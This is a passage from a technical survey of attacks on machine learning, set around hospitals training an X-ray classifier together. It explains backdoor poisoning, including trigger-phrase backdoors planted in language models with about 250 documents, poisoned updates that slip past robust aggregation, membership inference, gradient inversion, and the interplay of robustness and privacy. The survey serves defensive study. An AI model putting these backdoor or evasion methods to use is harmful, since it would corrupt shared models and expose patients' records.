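To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square in a corner, to some training images and labels them all "healthy". The network learns to associate the square with that answer. At test time, the attacker adds the square to a diseased patient's X-ray so that the network classifies it as healthy. Images without the square get normal predictions, so testing on clean images does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, such as the text that one make of scanner prints on its images, in which case nobody has to alter the image at test time.

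Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document consisted of a short extract from a normal document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

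The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

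Adding clean data may not remove a backdoor because clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does not correct the model's response to it. In label flipping, by contrast, each correctly labelled image of the same kind helps to counteract the falsely labelled ones.

The experiments covered only simple behaviours. When Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that developers use to make a model safe. The threshold of 250 is specific to their models and trigger, so it cannot be applied to an X-ray classifier. But if image classifiers behave similarly, the hospitals could not dilute a backdoor by recruiting more honest members. One hospital could supply 250 poisoned images by altering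 2.5% of its own records, which is 0.05% of the whole collection.

### Poisoned updates

In federated learning, a corrupted hospital that writes its own update has more freedom than one that only poisons its images, because it can send updates that no training data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a hospital that writes its own update can report any value.

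Model replacement gives an attacker almost full control of a plain average even if it does not know the other updates. Suppose that 30 clients have equal weight and the current parameters are θ. One client privately trains a model θ* that contains a backdoor. Its natural update would be θ* − θ, which averaging would shrink to a thirtieth, so it sends 30(θ* − θ) instead. The server then computes

θ + (1/30)[30(θ* − θ) + the sum of the 29 honest updates] = θ* + (1/30)(the sum of the honest updates).

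Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so a single round is enough to bring the shared model close to θ*. Among the 50 hospitals, one attacker would multiply its update by 50, or five acting together would each multiply theirs by ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that earlier researchers used this kind of scaling to plant a backdoor in a next-word prediction model, with a success rate above 90%.

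A server that can read individual updates can easily detect one that is 50 times as long as the rest. It can shorten any update that exceeds a maximum length, or use a robust aggregation rule that discards outliers. An attacker who expects these defences has to send an update that looks ordinary.

### Attacks hidden in the spread of honest updates

Honest updates differ because hospitals have different patients and scanners and draw different batches. Any defence has to tolerate this variation, and an attacker can hide within it. The attack called "A Little Is Enough" treats each of the d coordinates separately. The corrupted clients estimate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all send

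μ + zσ,

where z depends on the numbers of honest and corrupted clients. They do not have to see anyone else's updates for this. The five corrupted hospitals can train honestly on their own 50,000 records and use the results as a sample.

The size of z depends on how many hospitals the attackers control. Suppose the server takes the median, the middle one of the 50 values, in each coordinate. For the five attackers' value to be the median, 21 of the 45 honest values must lie beyond it. If honest values follow a normal distribution, z is about 0.08. With 20 corrupted hospitals, only six of the 30 honest values must lie beyond it and z could rise to 0.84, so four times as many attackers can push the result about ten times as far.

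An offset of 0.08σ is harmless in one coordinate, but many small changes that do not cancel add up, as in the linear example. The differences between honest hospitals vary from round to round and largely average out, while the attackers can push in the same direction every time. Distance-based defences also have trouble with such an update because it lies closer to the mean than most honest ones.

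Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced a stronger attack, Min-Max, in an earlier paper. The attacker chooses a harmful direction ω, such as the opposite of the average honest update μ, and sends μ + γω. It makes γ as large as possible while keeping its update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A server that compares updates by their distances from one another then has no clear basis for singling this one out.

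When a model has many parameters, the limit allows a malicious update to be about as far from the mean as a typical honest one. Suppose honest updates deviate from their mean independently, each by a distance s. In many dimensions, independent deviations are nearly at right angles to each other, so two honest updates are about √2·s apart. A malicious update at distance γ from the mean, also at right angles to the honest deviations, is √(γ² + s²) away from each honest one. Setting the two distances equal gives γ = s, although real updates are not fully independent, so the actual limit will differ. In the median example, the offset in "A Little Is Enough" was only 0.08s over all coordinates.

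If the attackers know the server's rule, they can replace the distance condition with that rule and search for the γ that does the most damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues also improved the choice of direction by training the current model to increase the loss on clean data. Their attacker scales the resulting update to the average length of honest updates, then searches for the best multiple.

### How many clients can an attacker corrupt?

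The strength of these attacks depends on the number of corrupted clients, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research assumes far too many. Published attacks on federated learning typically assumed that the attacker controlled at least 20% of clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into these phones, avoid detection and keep its software compatible with each new version of the app. After consulting surveys and practitioners, the researchers proposed realistic limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access to the device.

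They then tested untargeted attacks, which aim to reduce accuracy in general, in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. Within the proposed limits, simple defences such as a cap on the length of updates kept the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point or less. Even plain averaging seemed robust, as data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.6% to 85.1%. The attacks had little effect mainly because the server selects only a few clients per round. In the largest simulation, it chose 50 out of 34,000 for each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of those clients are corrupted, the attacker controls about three, which together take part only two or three times in the whole training run.

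The case for simple defences is convincing for phones, but the case for plain averaging is weaker than it looks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy by the best round of each run, so an attack that wrecked the model in round 400 would barely lower this figure. They acknowledge that a single selected attacker can stop an undefended model from learning anything further. An operator would benefit from the earlier, better rounds only by noticing the collapse and restoring an old version. The paper also gives conflicting figures for model poisoning on its handwriting dataset, with a loss of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results.

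With 50 hospitals as clients, one corrupted hospital is already 2% of the total, or 200 times the proposed limit for model poisoning, and every hospital takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical here because hospitals and banks are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software, which an intruder would have to control for a long time. They did not test model poisoning in such groups. They tested data poisoning and found no effect even with plain averaging, but they assumed that a small percentage of patients or customers supplied false data, not that someone controlled a tenth of the institutions. The safety of plain averaging for the 50 hospitals therefore depends on nobody gaining lasting access to a hospital's training computer, although model replacement needs that access for only one round.

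The conclusion also does not extend to backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, though it fails as an untargeted attack. The later result of Souly and colleagues, although it concerns centrally trained language models, also suggests that backdoors remain a threat. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a small percentage of corrupted clients in a very large system may be enough to plant one. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that operators can keep out fake clients. Where registration is open, an attacker might create clients far more cheaply than it could break into phones.

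Xiong and colleagues accept that poisoning is less effective in realistic systems than its inventors claimed, and conclude that researchers should pay more attention to evasion. Their attacker needs only one client, current or former, whatever the size of the system. Expelling a corrupted hospital would stop its poisoned updates, but the hospital would keep its last copy of the model and could still use it to make adversarial X-rays.

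## How attacks extract training data

An expelled hospital can also learn something about the other hospitals' patients from the copy of the model it keeps, because the model behaves slightly differently on its training records than on new ones. The updates that hospitals send during training can reveal patient data more directly, because each update depends on only one hospital's records.

### Membership inference

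In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the trainer used it. That fact alone can be sensitive. If the hospitals had collected their X-rays only from cancer clinics, membership would reveal a patient's diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A referee trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker knows the record's correct label, can query the model and must guess whether the record was used in training.

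The simplest attack labels a record a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on members. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it most confidently labels members. Easy images have a low loss whether or not the network has trained on them. The attack was reliable only at identifying non-members, as the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

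Average accuracy does not show whether an attack can reliably identify anyone. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right for every patient. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably identifies anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members detected) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members).

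The false-positive rate has to be low because non-members usually far outnumber members. In a city of a million people, 10,000 of whom are in the training set, an attack that detects half the members at a false-positive rate of 10% flags 5,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly. An attack that detects a tenth of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 1,000 correctly and 990 wrongly, which is accurate enough for the attacker to act on. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss-threshold attack detected no members.

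Early attacks applied the same threshold to every record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that attacks are much stronger when the threshold is adjusted for each record. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, makes this adjustment by estimating how a model would treat the record with and without that record in its training data. LiRA attacks one X-ray as follows.

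1. Collect data similar to the training set and train many "shadow" models on random parts of it, half of them with the X-ray and half without. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets.
2. Query each shadow model for p, the probability it assigns to the X-ray's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). The probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1, whereas φ roughly follows a normal distribution.
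3. Fit one Gaussian to the φ values from the models that trained on the X-ray and another to the values from the models that did not.
4. Compute φ for the victim's model, and divide its density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second.
5. Call the X-ray a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold, chosen to give the desired false-positive rate.

Suppose that for a difficult X-ray, φ averages 5 in the models that trained on it and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The victim's model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, so φ is log(99), or about 4.6. This value is about 27 times as likely if the X-ray was a member as if it was not. For an easy X-ray, the two averages might be 4.8 and 4.5. The same value of φ is then about equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence either way.

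An attacker with many targets can reuse the same shadow models, because each record is in a random half of them. An "offline" version of the attack takes less compute. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) explains that this version does not need the distribution for members. The attacker trains only models without the record and checks whether the victim's φ is unusually high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

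| Attack | Members detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models, applied only to outliers | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% |
| A loss threshold for each record (2019) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no attack could detect more than 0.27% of members at this false-positive rate, a limit that attacks on ordinarily trained models far exceed.

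These figures may still overstate the risk from a carefully trained model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that the networks in such tests are often far too confident on their training data. The standard CIFAR-10 network in their experiments had an average loss of 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on test images, 71 times as high, although its accuracy differed by only six percentage points. They then trained with more varied image alterations, dropout (randomly switching off neurons) and a stronger penalty on large parameters. The ratio of test loss to training loss fell to 1.9, test accuracy rose slightly, and LiRA's detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% dropped from 10.3% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet reduced that detection rate to 0.5%. The hospitals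 can adopt the first set of measures but not fine-tuning, because they start from random parameters.

A real attacker must also choose the threshold without knowing how the victim's model scores its own members. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold from shadow models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate on the more carefully trained network averaged 0.033%. If 1% of the candidates were members, on average 67% of the flagged records would be members. They argue that this uncertainty gives people plausible deniability, but do not claim that it removes the risk. For a flagged patient, a rise in the probability of membership from 1% to 67% is still a serious disclosure. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would cap that probability at 2.7%.

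The records LiRA flagged also varied greatly between training runs, so the hospitals could not protect their patients by running the attack once and deleting the records it flagged.

Corrupted hospitals are well placed to use LiRA because they know the network's architecture and training procedure, and five of them have 50,000 similar records for training shadow models. Some defences, notably adversarial training, can make the attack easier by widening the gap between members and non-members.

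### Reading records from a gradient

A curious server does not need a candidate record, because it can try to reconstruct records from the updates it receives. In the simplest case, it only has to divide. Take one neuron in a fully connected layer, which multiplies every input value by a weight and adds an offset called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Suppose a client computes the gradient of its loss on a single record (x₁, x₂), and a neuron that takes this record as input computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b before its activation. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with z, the gradient for the bias is g, and the gradients for the two weights are gx₁ and gx₂. A server that receives 0.5 for the bias and 0.10 and 0.35 for the weights can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get the exact input, (0.2, 0.7). This works for any active neuron for which g is not zero.

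When the client uses several records, the server receives only the average of their gradients. Suppose the client adds a second record, (0.6, 0.1), for which g is 0.3. The average gradients are 0.4 for the bias and 0.14 and 0.19 for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives (0.35, 0.475), a mixture that matches neither record. Most image classifiers also begin with convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and have fully connected layers only at the end. Division at those final layers recovers intermediate features instead of pixels.

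For batches and deeper networks, the server can search for the records instead. If g is now the whole gradient that the client sent, the server looks for images x′ and labels y′ that

minimise dist(∇L(θ; x′, y′), g) + λR(x′).

∇L is the average gradient that the candidate images would produce, and "dist" measures its distance from the real gradient g. The term R penalises images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets its weight. The server starts from random noise, computes its gradient, changes the pixels to bring that gradient closer to g, and repeats. The server often infers the labels first, directly from g. This step alone can reveal how many images of each class were in the batch, and so how many of the patients had the disease.

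The search gets harder as the number of unknown pixels grows. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on the reconstruction error that includes a term proportional to the square root of batch size times image resolution. The proof assumes that the search has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for deep networks, so the formula is only a guide. Du and colleagues proved that if a batch contains more input values than the model has parameters, different batches can produce the same gradient. Fifty X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels contain about 13 million values, which is more than the number of parameters in many networks. The server may still be able to rule out most of the alternative batches because they do not look like X-rays.

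Some attackers narrow the search with a generator, a network that produces realistic images from a short list of numbers. The server searches for these numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting image looks sharper, but its details may come from the generator rather than the training data.

### How practical is gradient inversion?

Du and colleagues concluded from a series of tests that gradient inversion is fragile. They used LPIPS to measure the perceptual difference between original and reconstructed images, and treated images scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four CIFAR-10 images, direct search over pixels scored 0.02 after one local update, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Searching with a generator remained effective for slightly more updates, scoring 0.10 after two and 0.16 after four. When the client trained on ten small batches in turn, both methods scored about 0.14,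 and knowing the client's batch size did not help the attacker.

Larger images were harder to reconstruct, even when the client sent a single exact gradient. The attacks worked well only below 64 × 64 pixels and with fewer than about 30 images. Fine details disappeared first. A reconstructed photograph of a clock, for example, showed its outline but not the time. Du and colleagues also attacked nine networks repeatedly over 100 rounds of training. For one of them, VGG-11, reconstruction stopped working after about 15 rounds.

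Rounding each number in the update to two bits stopped the attacks on one combination of network and dataset and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping the update had almost no effect on the attacks, even when the limit was tight enough to harm accuracy. Du and colleagues also found that most kinds of processing preserve accuracy, but this broader finding is less convincing because they counted a loss of up to 30% as acceptable.

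For a server that only observes, the evidence favours their conclusion. Guo and colleagues independently found that direct search is the most practical attack because it needs no extra data, but that ordinary federated averaging resists it. Attacks that use generators needed a suitable pre-trained generator, an auxiliary dataset or a particular activation function. The first few rounds remain the most exposed, and safer later rounds do not help a patient whose X-ray has already leaked.

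The advice on architecture is less settled. Guo and colleagues recommend more complicated networks, but Du and colleagues found that two common features of such networks make inversion easier: skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to a later layer, and blocks that apply filters of several sizes at once. Removing a single skip connection from ResNet-18 made the reconstructions fail. The hospitals should therefore test their own network with inversion attacks before relying on its complexity.

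### Servers that alter the model

There is more reason to worry if the server can change the parameters it sends out. *No More Guessing* describes an attack that can separate the records in a large batch and confirm that each reconstruction is correct. It targets networks whose first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In such a layer, a record contributes to a neuron's gradient only if it activates that neuron.

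The server gives all neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so each activates at a different threshold. Suppose three records have weighted input sums of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A neuron that activates above 0.4 responds to the second and third records, and one that activates above 0.7 responds only to the third. The server also sets the later layers so that it can put the two neurons' gradients on the same scale. When it subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's, the third record's contribution cancels out and only the second record's remains. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient returns the second record exactly.

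The server does not know in advance how many records lie between two thresholds, so in the next round it divides the interval further and changes the weights of the last layer. If each new interval contains at most one record, the old difference is a weighted sum of the new ones. This is almost never true if an interval contains two or more, because the new weights change the records' contributions by different factors. The server can thus test its result without seeing the original data. This is particularly useful for tables of numbers, where a bad reconstruction is harder to recognise than in a photograph.

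In one test, a client held 2,048 census records and sent one exact gradient per round. The attack recovered all the records in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds with its best setting, and about 8% of its reconstructions were false with a poor setting.

Local training weakened the attack but did not stop it. A client with 1,024 records trained for five epochs in batches of 128, or 40 steps per round. After 30 rounds, the server had recovered about 259 records correctly, along with 27 false ones. Several local steps are therefore not always enough to prevent inversion. However, the client used a very small step size of 0.0001, which probably helped the attack by keeping the model close to the version the server had sent. The tests also used fully connected networks, so the result applies more directly to hospitals that train on laboratory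 values than to those that train a convolutional X-ray classifier.

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that malicious servers cannot be both highly effective and hard to detect. If a server inserts an extra layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores the layer, because the client's own copy of the network does not have it. If a server edits the parameters by hand, it leaves patterns that a client can look for. Wang and Li did not test the attack in *No More Guessing*, which came later. That attack gives every neuron in the first layer identical weights, so a client that inspected the layer would have good reason to refuse the model.

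The SEER attack is harder to spot because the server trains the model's parameters to leak data, together with a secret decoder, instead of editing them by hand. It can extract one image from a batch of 512, such as the darkest, with a success rate above 90%. Wang and Li traced this success to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each image's values using the average over the whole batch. This makes each image's gradient depend on the other images, which helps the server single one out. They argue that without batch normalisation, the chance of isolating one image falls to about 37%. The hospitals could therefore use group normalisation, which treats each image separately. Running several local training steps also overwrites the server's changes.

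Wang and Li also built a detector that runs before local training. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its records and checks whether the mean, spread or largest value in the most vulnerable layers changes abnormally. The check took less than a second. In an honest ResNet-18, the highest anomaly score stayed below 4,000 over many rounds, while under one known attack it reached almost 100 billion. Wang and Li present the detector as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, but their main results cover only that attack, which an existing test could detect. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to train a model that passes it.

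### Property inference and data extraction

Other attacks, known as property inference, reveal facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of women or of patients with a certain disease. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a version that needs only the model's outputs. The attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different proportions, sends them all the same queries and trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from their answers. The attacker then applies this classifier to the victim model's answers. A corrupted hospital could use this method to estimate how common a disease is among the other hospitals' patients, a fact that the hospitals' threat model leaves unprotected.

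In data extraction, the attacker recovers the training records themselves. Language models are particularly exposed because their output has the same form as their training data. The attacker generates many passages and uses membership inference to pick out the ones the model has probably memorised. Carlini and colleagues note that missing some memorised passages does little harm to such an attack, whereas false positives make its results less useful. This is another reason to judge membership inference at low false-positive rates.

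Gradient inversion is less developed for language models. Du and colleagues consider it a limited threat so far, partly because training batches can contain millions of tokens and clients often send updates for only some of the parameters. They also note that similarity to the original text is a poor measure of leakage. A reconstruction with one wrong letter can have a different meaning, and a single correct name in an otherwise garbled sentence may identify someone.

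### Attackers who combine methods

Most research tests one attack at a time, but an attacker can use the result of one to improve another. Liu and colleagues tested four such combinations on deployed models. In one, the attacker measures how much it has to alter an image before the model changes its answer. This amount tends to differ between members and non-members, so it helps the attacker infer membership. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of membership inference from 66.4% to 85.1%. The same approach raised the accuracy of property inference from 89.0% to 96.0%. Using property inference to correct the results of membership inference raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 66.9%. These are average accuracies, so they do not show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence.

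Attackers with different goals can also work together. In an example from *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), one attacker queries a model many times to find an adversarial image. A second attacker could buy the other outputs, which the first would normally discard, and use them to train a copy of the model for a privacy attack.

Poisoning can also make later privacy attacks more effective. Suppose a corrupted hospital has an old copy of a patient's X-ray, which shows the disease, and wants to know whether another hospital contributed it. It adds several copies labelled "healthy" to its own data. A model trained without the genuine record will confidently classify the image as healthy. If the genuine record is present, its correct label counteracts the poisoned copies. The two Gaussians in LiRA therefore move apart, even for an easy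 X-ray that gave no evidence of membership before. The attacker has to train its shadow models with the same poisoned copies.

Duddu and colleagues found five earlier papers in which poisoning strengthened membership inference, five in which it strengthened property inference and seven in which it strengthened data reconstruction. They explain that poisoning can make some records more unusual or increase the difference between how a model treats members and non-members, and that privacy attacks exploit both effects. They use such shared factors to predict which pairs of attacks will reinforce each other. Their experiments supported their prediction that poisoning would not help an attacker to copy a model, but this was the only pair in their tables for which they predicted no benefit. The method is a useful reminder to test combinations, but it does little to identify the most dangerous ones.

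The hospitals cannot assess the risks of poisoning and privacy attacks separately, since the same corrupted members may attempt both. Limiting poisoned data or updates also limits how far an attacker can expose other people's records. Differential privacy covers this kind of collusion without modification. Its inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those an attacker has filled with poisoned records, so poisoning can strengthen an attack only up to the limit set by ε and δ.

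## How a defence for one goal affects the other

The hospitals may not get both protections in full by training on adversarial X-rays and adding DP-SGD, even though differential privacy holds when some of the data are poisoned. In experiments on each defence, adversarial training usually makes membership inference easier, and DP-SGD often makes evasion easier, though the effect of DP-SGD depends heavily on the clipping bound and the step size.

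### How resistance to evasion exposes training records

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests six defences against membership inference. Three of them train on altered images: standard adversarial training with PGD, a version that penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, and a version that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered copy. The other three, called "verifiable" defences, compute an upper bound on the loss that any change within r could cause, and train the network to lower that bound. For instance, interval bound propagation turns each pixel into a range of possible values and passes the ranges through the layers.

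Half of the candidate records were members. The researchers converted the share of correct guesses into a "membership advantage", which is twice the excess over 50%. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

| Dataset | Correct guesses, ordinary training | Correct guesses, most exposed robust model | Advantage multiplied by | Defence used in that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (r = 8/255) | 55.9% | 76.1% | 4.5 | Interval bound propagation |
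| Fashion-MNIST (r = 0.1) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 2 | PGD adversarial training |
| CIFAR-10 (r = 8/255) | 57.4% | 75.7% | 3.5 | PGD adversarial training |

Adversarial training leaks more than ordinary training because it teaches the network to give the right answer everywhere within r of each training image, not only at the image itself, so each record shapes the model across a whole neighbourhood. To measure this influence, Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images at a time, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on the missing images changed. Across 60 images, the adversarially trained network was more sensitive to the removals than the ordinary one.

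The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is much less robust on new images than on its training images. Under attack, it classified 96.1% of training images correctly, but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker could exploit this gap by guessing that an image was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly after PGD has altered it. This crude rule would be right for 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, or about 75% on average.

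The first of the paper's two new attacks refines this idea by altering the candidate image with PGD and checking whether the network's confidence in the correct label stays above a threshold. On Yale Face, this raised the share of correct guesses against the PGD-trained network from 61.7% with unaltered images to 68.8%. On CIFAR-10, it added less than a percentage point. A rough value of the r used in training works almost as well as the exact one. The second attack, for verifiable defences, uses the defence's own calculation to find the lowest confidence that any allowed change could produce, and compares that figure with a threshold. This attack produced the 76.1% on Yale Face, and a corrupted hospital could run either one.

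Greater robustness increased leakage as long as the network could fit its training data. On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57% of the time when adversarial training was applied to none of the images, 67% when it was applied to half, 72% for three quarters and 76% for all of them. Raising r from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the attack's accuracy from 67% to 76%. A network that cannot fit the neighbourhoods leaks less. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with the three verifiable defences reached only 75% to 90% accuracy on their training images, and the attacks against them were right at most 53% of the time, less than against the ordinary network. The paper's statement that all six defences increase the risk is therefore true on Yale Face but not on every dataset.

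Better generalisation also reduced the leak. Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network treat clean and altered images alike. On Yale Face, accuracy on attacked test images rose from 77.6% to 88.5%, and the success rate of the best privacy attack fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. The privacy attack's advantage over chance was still more than twice its advantage against the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, its success rate fell almost to chance, but ordinary test accuracy dropped by four points. They also tried temperature scaling, which makes the published probabilities less extreme. This would help against outside users who see only predictions, but a corrupted hospital can read the original scores from its own copy of the model.

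The 2019 results are a weak guide to the size of the risk today. They are average success rates, mostly from attacks that apply a single threshold to all records, so they don't show whether an attacker could identify anyone with confidence or how many members LiRA could detect. The best robust networks also now generalise far better than they did then. If the gap between training and test images causes the leak, a network with 74% robust accuracy should reveal less about each real record than one with 47%. The 2019 experiments cannot confirm this prediction, and a proper test would run LiRA with adversarially trained shadow models.

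### How clipping and noise affect evasion

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network switches from one label to another. An evasion attack succeeds if it can push an image across a boundary without exceeding r, so a network is easier to fool when its boundaries run close to the data or wind around it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) attributes the lower robustness of privately trained models to slower convergence. The boundary ends up less smooth because clipping shortens the largest gradients, which often come from the difficult images that would otherwise correct it, and noise moves the parameters in directions unrelated to the task.

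*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) compares the same small network trained with and without DP-SGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The private training used σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5. On clean digits, the private network was 2.6 percentage points less accurate. Under a 40-step PGD attack with r = 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy was 80.4% and the private one's was 60.9%, a gap of 19.5 points. At r = 0.3, both networks were almost always wrong.

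Geometric measurements were consistent with these results. The average distance from a digit to the nearest boundary, estimated by treating the network as locally linear, was about 15% shorter in the private network, and the largest curvature of its loss was about 100 times as great.

Image changes that were not designed as attacks also harmed the private network more than the ordinary one. Across 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur and rotation, accuracy averaged 90.7% for the ordinary network and 74.7% for the private one. With changes in brightness, the figures were 96.7% and 27.6%. This matters for the hospitals because brightness and contrast routinely differ between scanners.

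Tursynbek and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of noise and clipping in DP-SGD. More noise reduced robustness. Tighter clipping also reduced it when they held the absolute amount of noise fixed, but this test does not isolate clipping, because shrinking the gradients makes the same noise larger relative to them.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they trained some of their networks with clipping but no noise. They used two small architectures, the classic LeNet and one of their own, on MNIST. One of their attacks was the boundary attack, which needs only the network's decisions. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The table gives the share of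 digits for which this attack found an adversarial image within a Euclidean distance of 1 from the original.

| Training | Success against LeNet | Success against the custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Clipping only, C = 1 | 38.0% | 19.5% |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% |

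Clipping alone had little effect on the custom network but made LeNet easier to attack. The worst results came from combining noise with a large clipping bound C. The two rows with σ = 1.3 have the same ε, because privacy depends on the ratio of noise to clipping bound, but the attack on the custom network succeeded four times as often at C = 10. At a fixed σ, raising C from 1 to 10 multiplies the noise by ten, while the useful part of the gradient grows by less if many gradients are already shorter than 10. The step size was the same in both cases, so the parameters underwent much larger random changes at C = 10.

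Some private settings appeared slightly more robust than ordinary training. With C = 1, the custom network resisted the boundary attack more often than its ordinarily trained version when the allowed distance was 2. LeNet improved less at that distance, and at distance 1 it was easier to attack in every private setting than with ordinary training.

Boenisch and colleagues also explain why an evaluator might miss the damage. Against the custom network with C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled the network on every image, but the boundary attack fooled these versions of the network most easily. Many of their internal gradients were exactly zero and others were extremely large, so PGD had no useful direction to follow. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful to an attack but the network does not become harder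 to fool. Tursynbek and colleagues had seen the same plateau, which seemed to suggest that strong noise could increase robustness. The hospitals should therefore attack a private classifier with at least one method that does not use gradients.

In a passage on how privacy harms robustness, Cresswell misreports a result from this study, writing that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference from 19% to 95%. This would mean that differential privacy had greatly strengthened an attack it is designed to limit. In the study, the figures are success rates for the boundary attack, an evasion attack, against the custom network. The attack succeeded 19.1% of the time after normal training and 95.3% after DP-SGD training with σ = 2 and C = 5. Boenisch and colleagues chose that private setting as an example of gradient masking, so it is not typical of DP-SGD either.

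### A theory of the noise

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses how the privacy noise could cause this weakness. The network it studies has one layer of filters, each a list of weights that the network multiplies with a patch of the image. Each image has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other only random noise. An attacker who changes a patch shifts a filter's output by the sum of each change times its weight, so the same changes can shift the output further when the weights are larger.

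Privacy noise enlarges the weights without making them more useful. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker with r = 0.03 could shift the score by 0.3. If training noise adds a random value with standard deviation 0.03 to each weight, the average size of a weight rises to about 0.025, and the attacker can shift the score by about 0.76.

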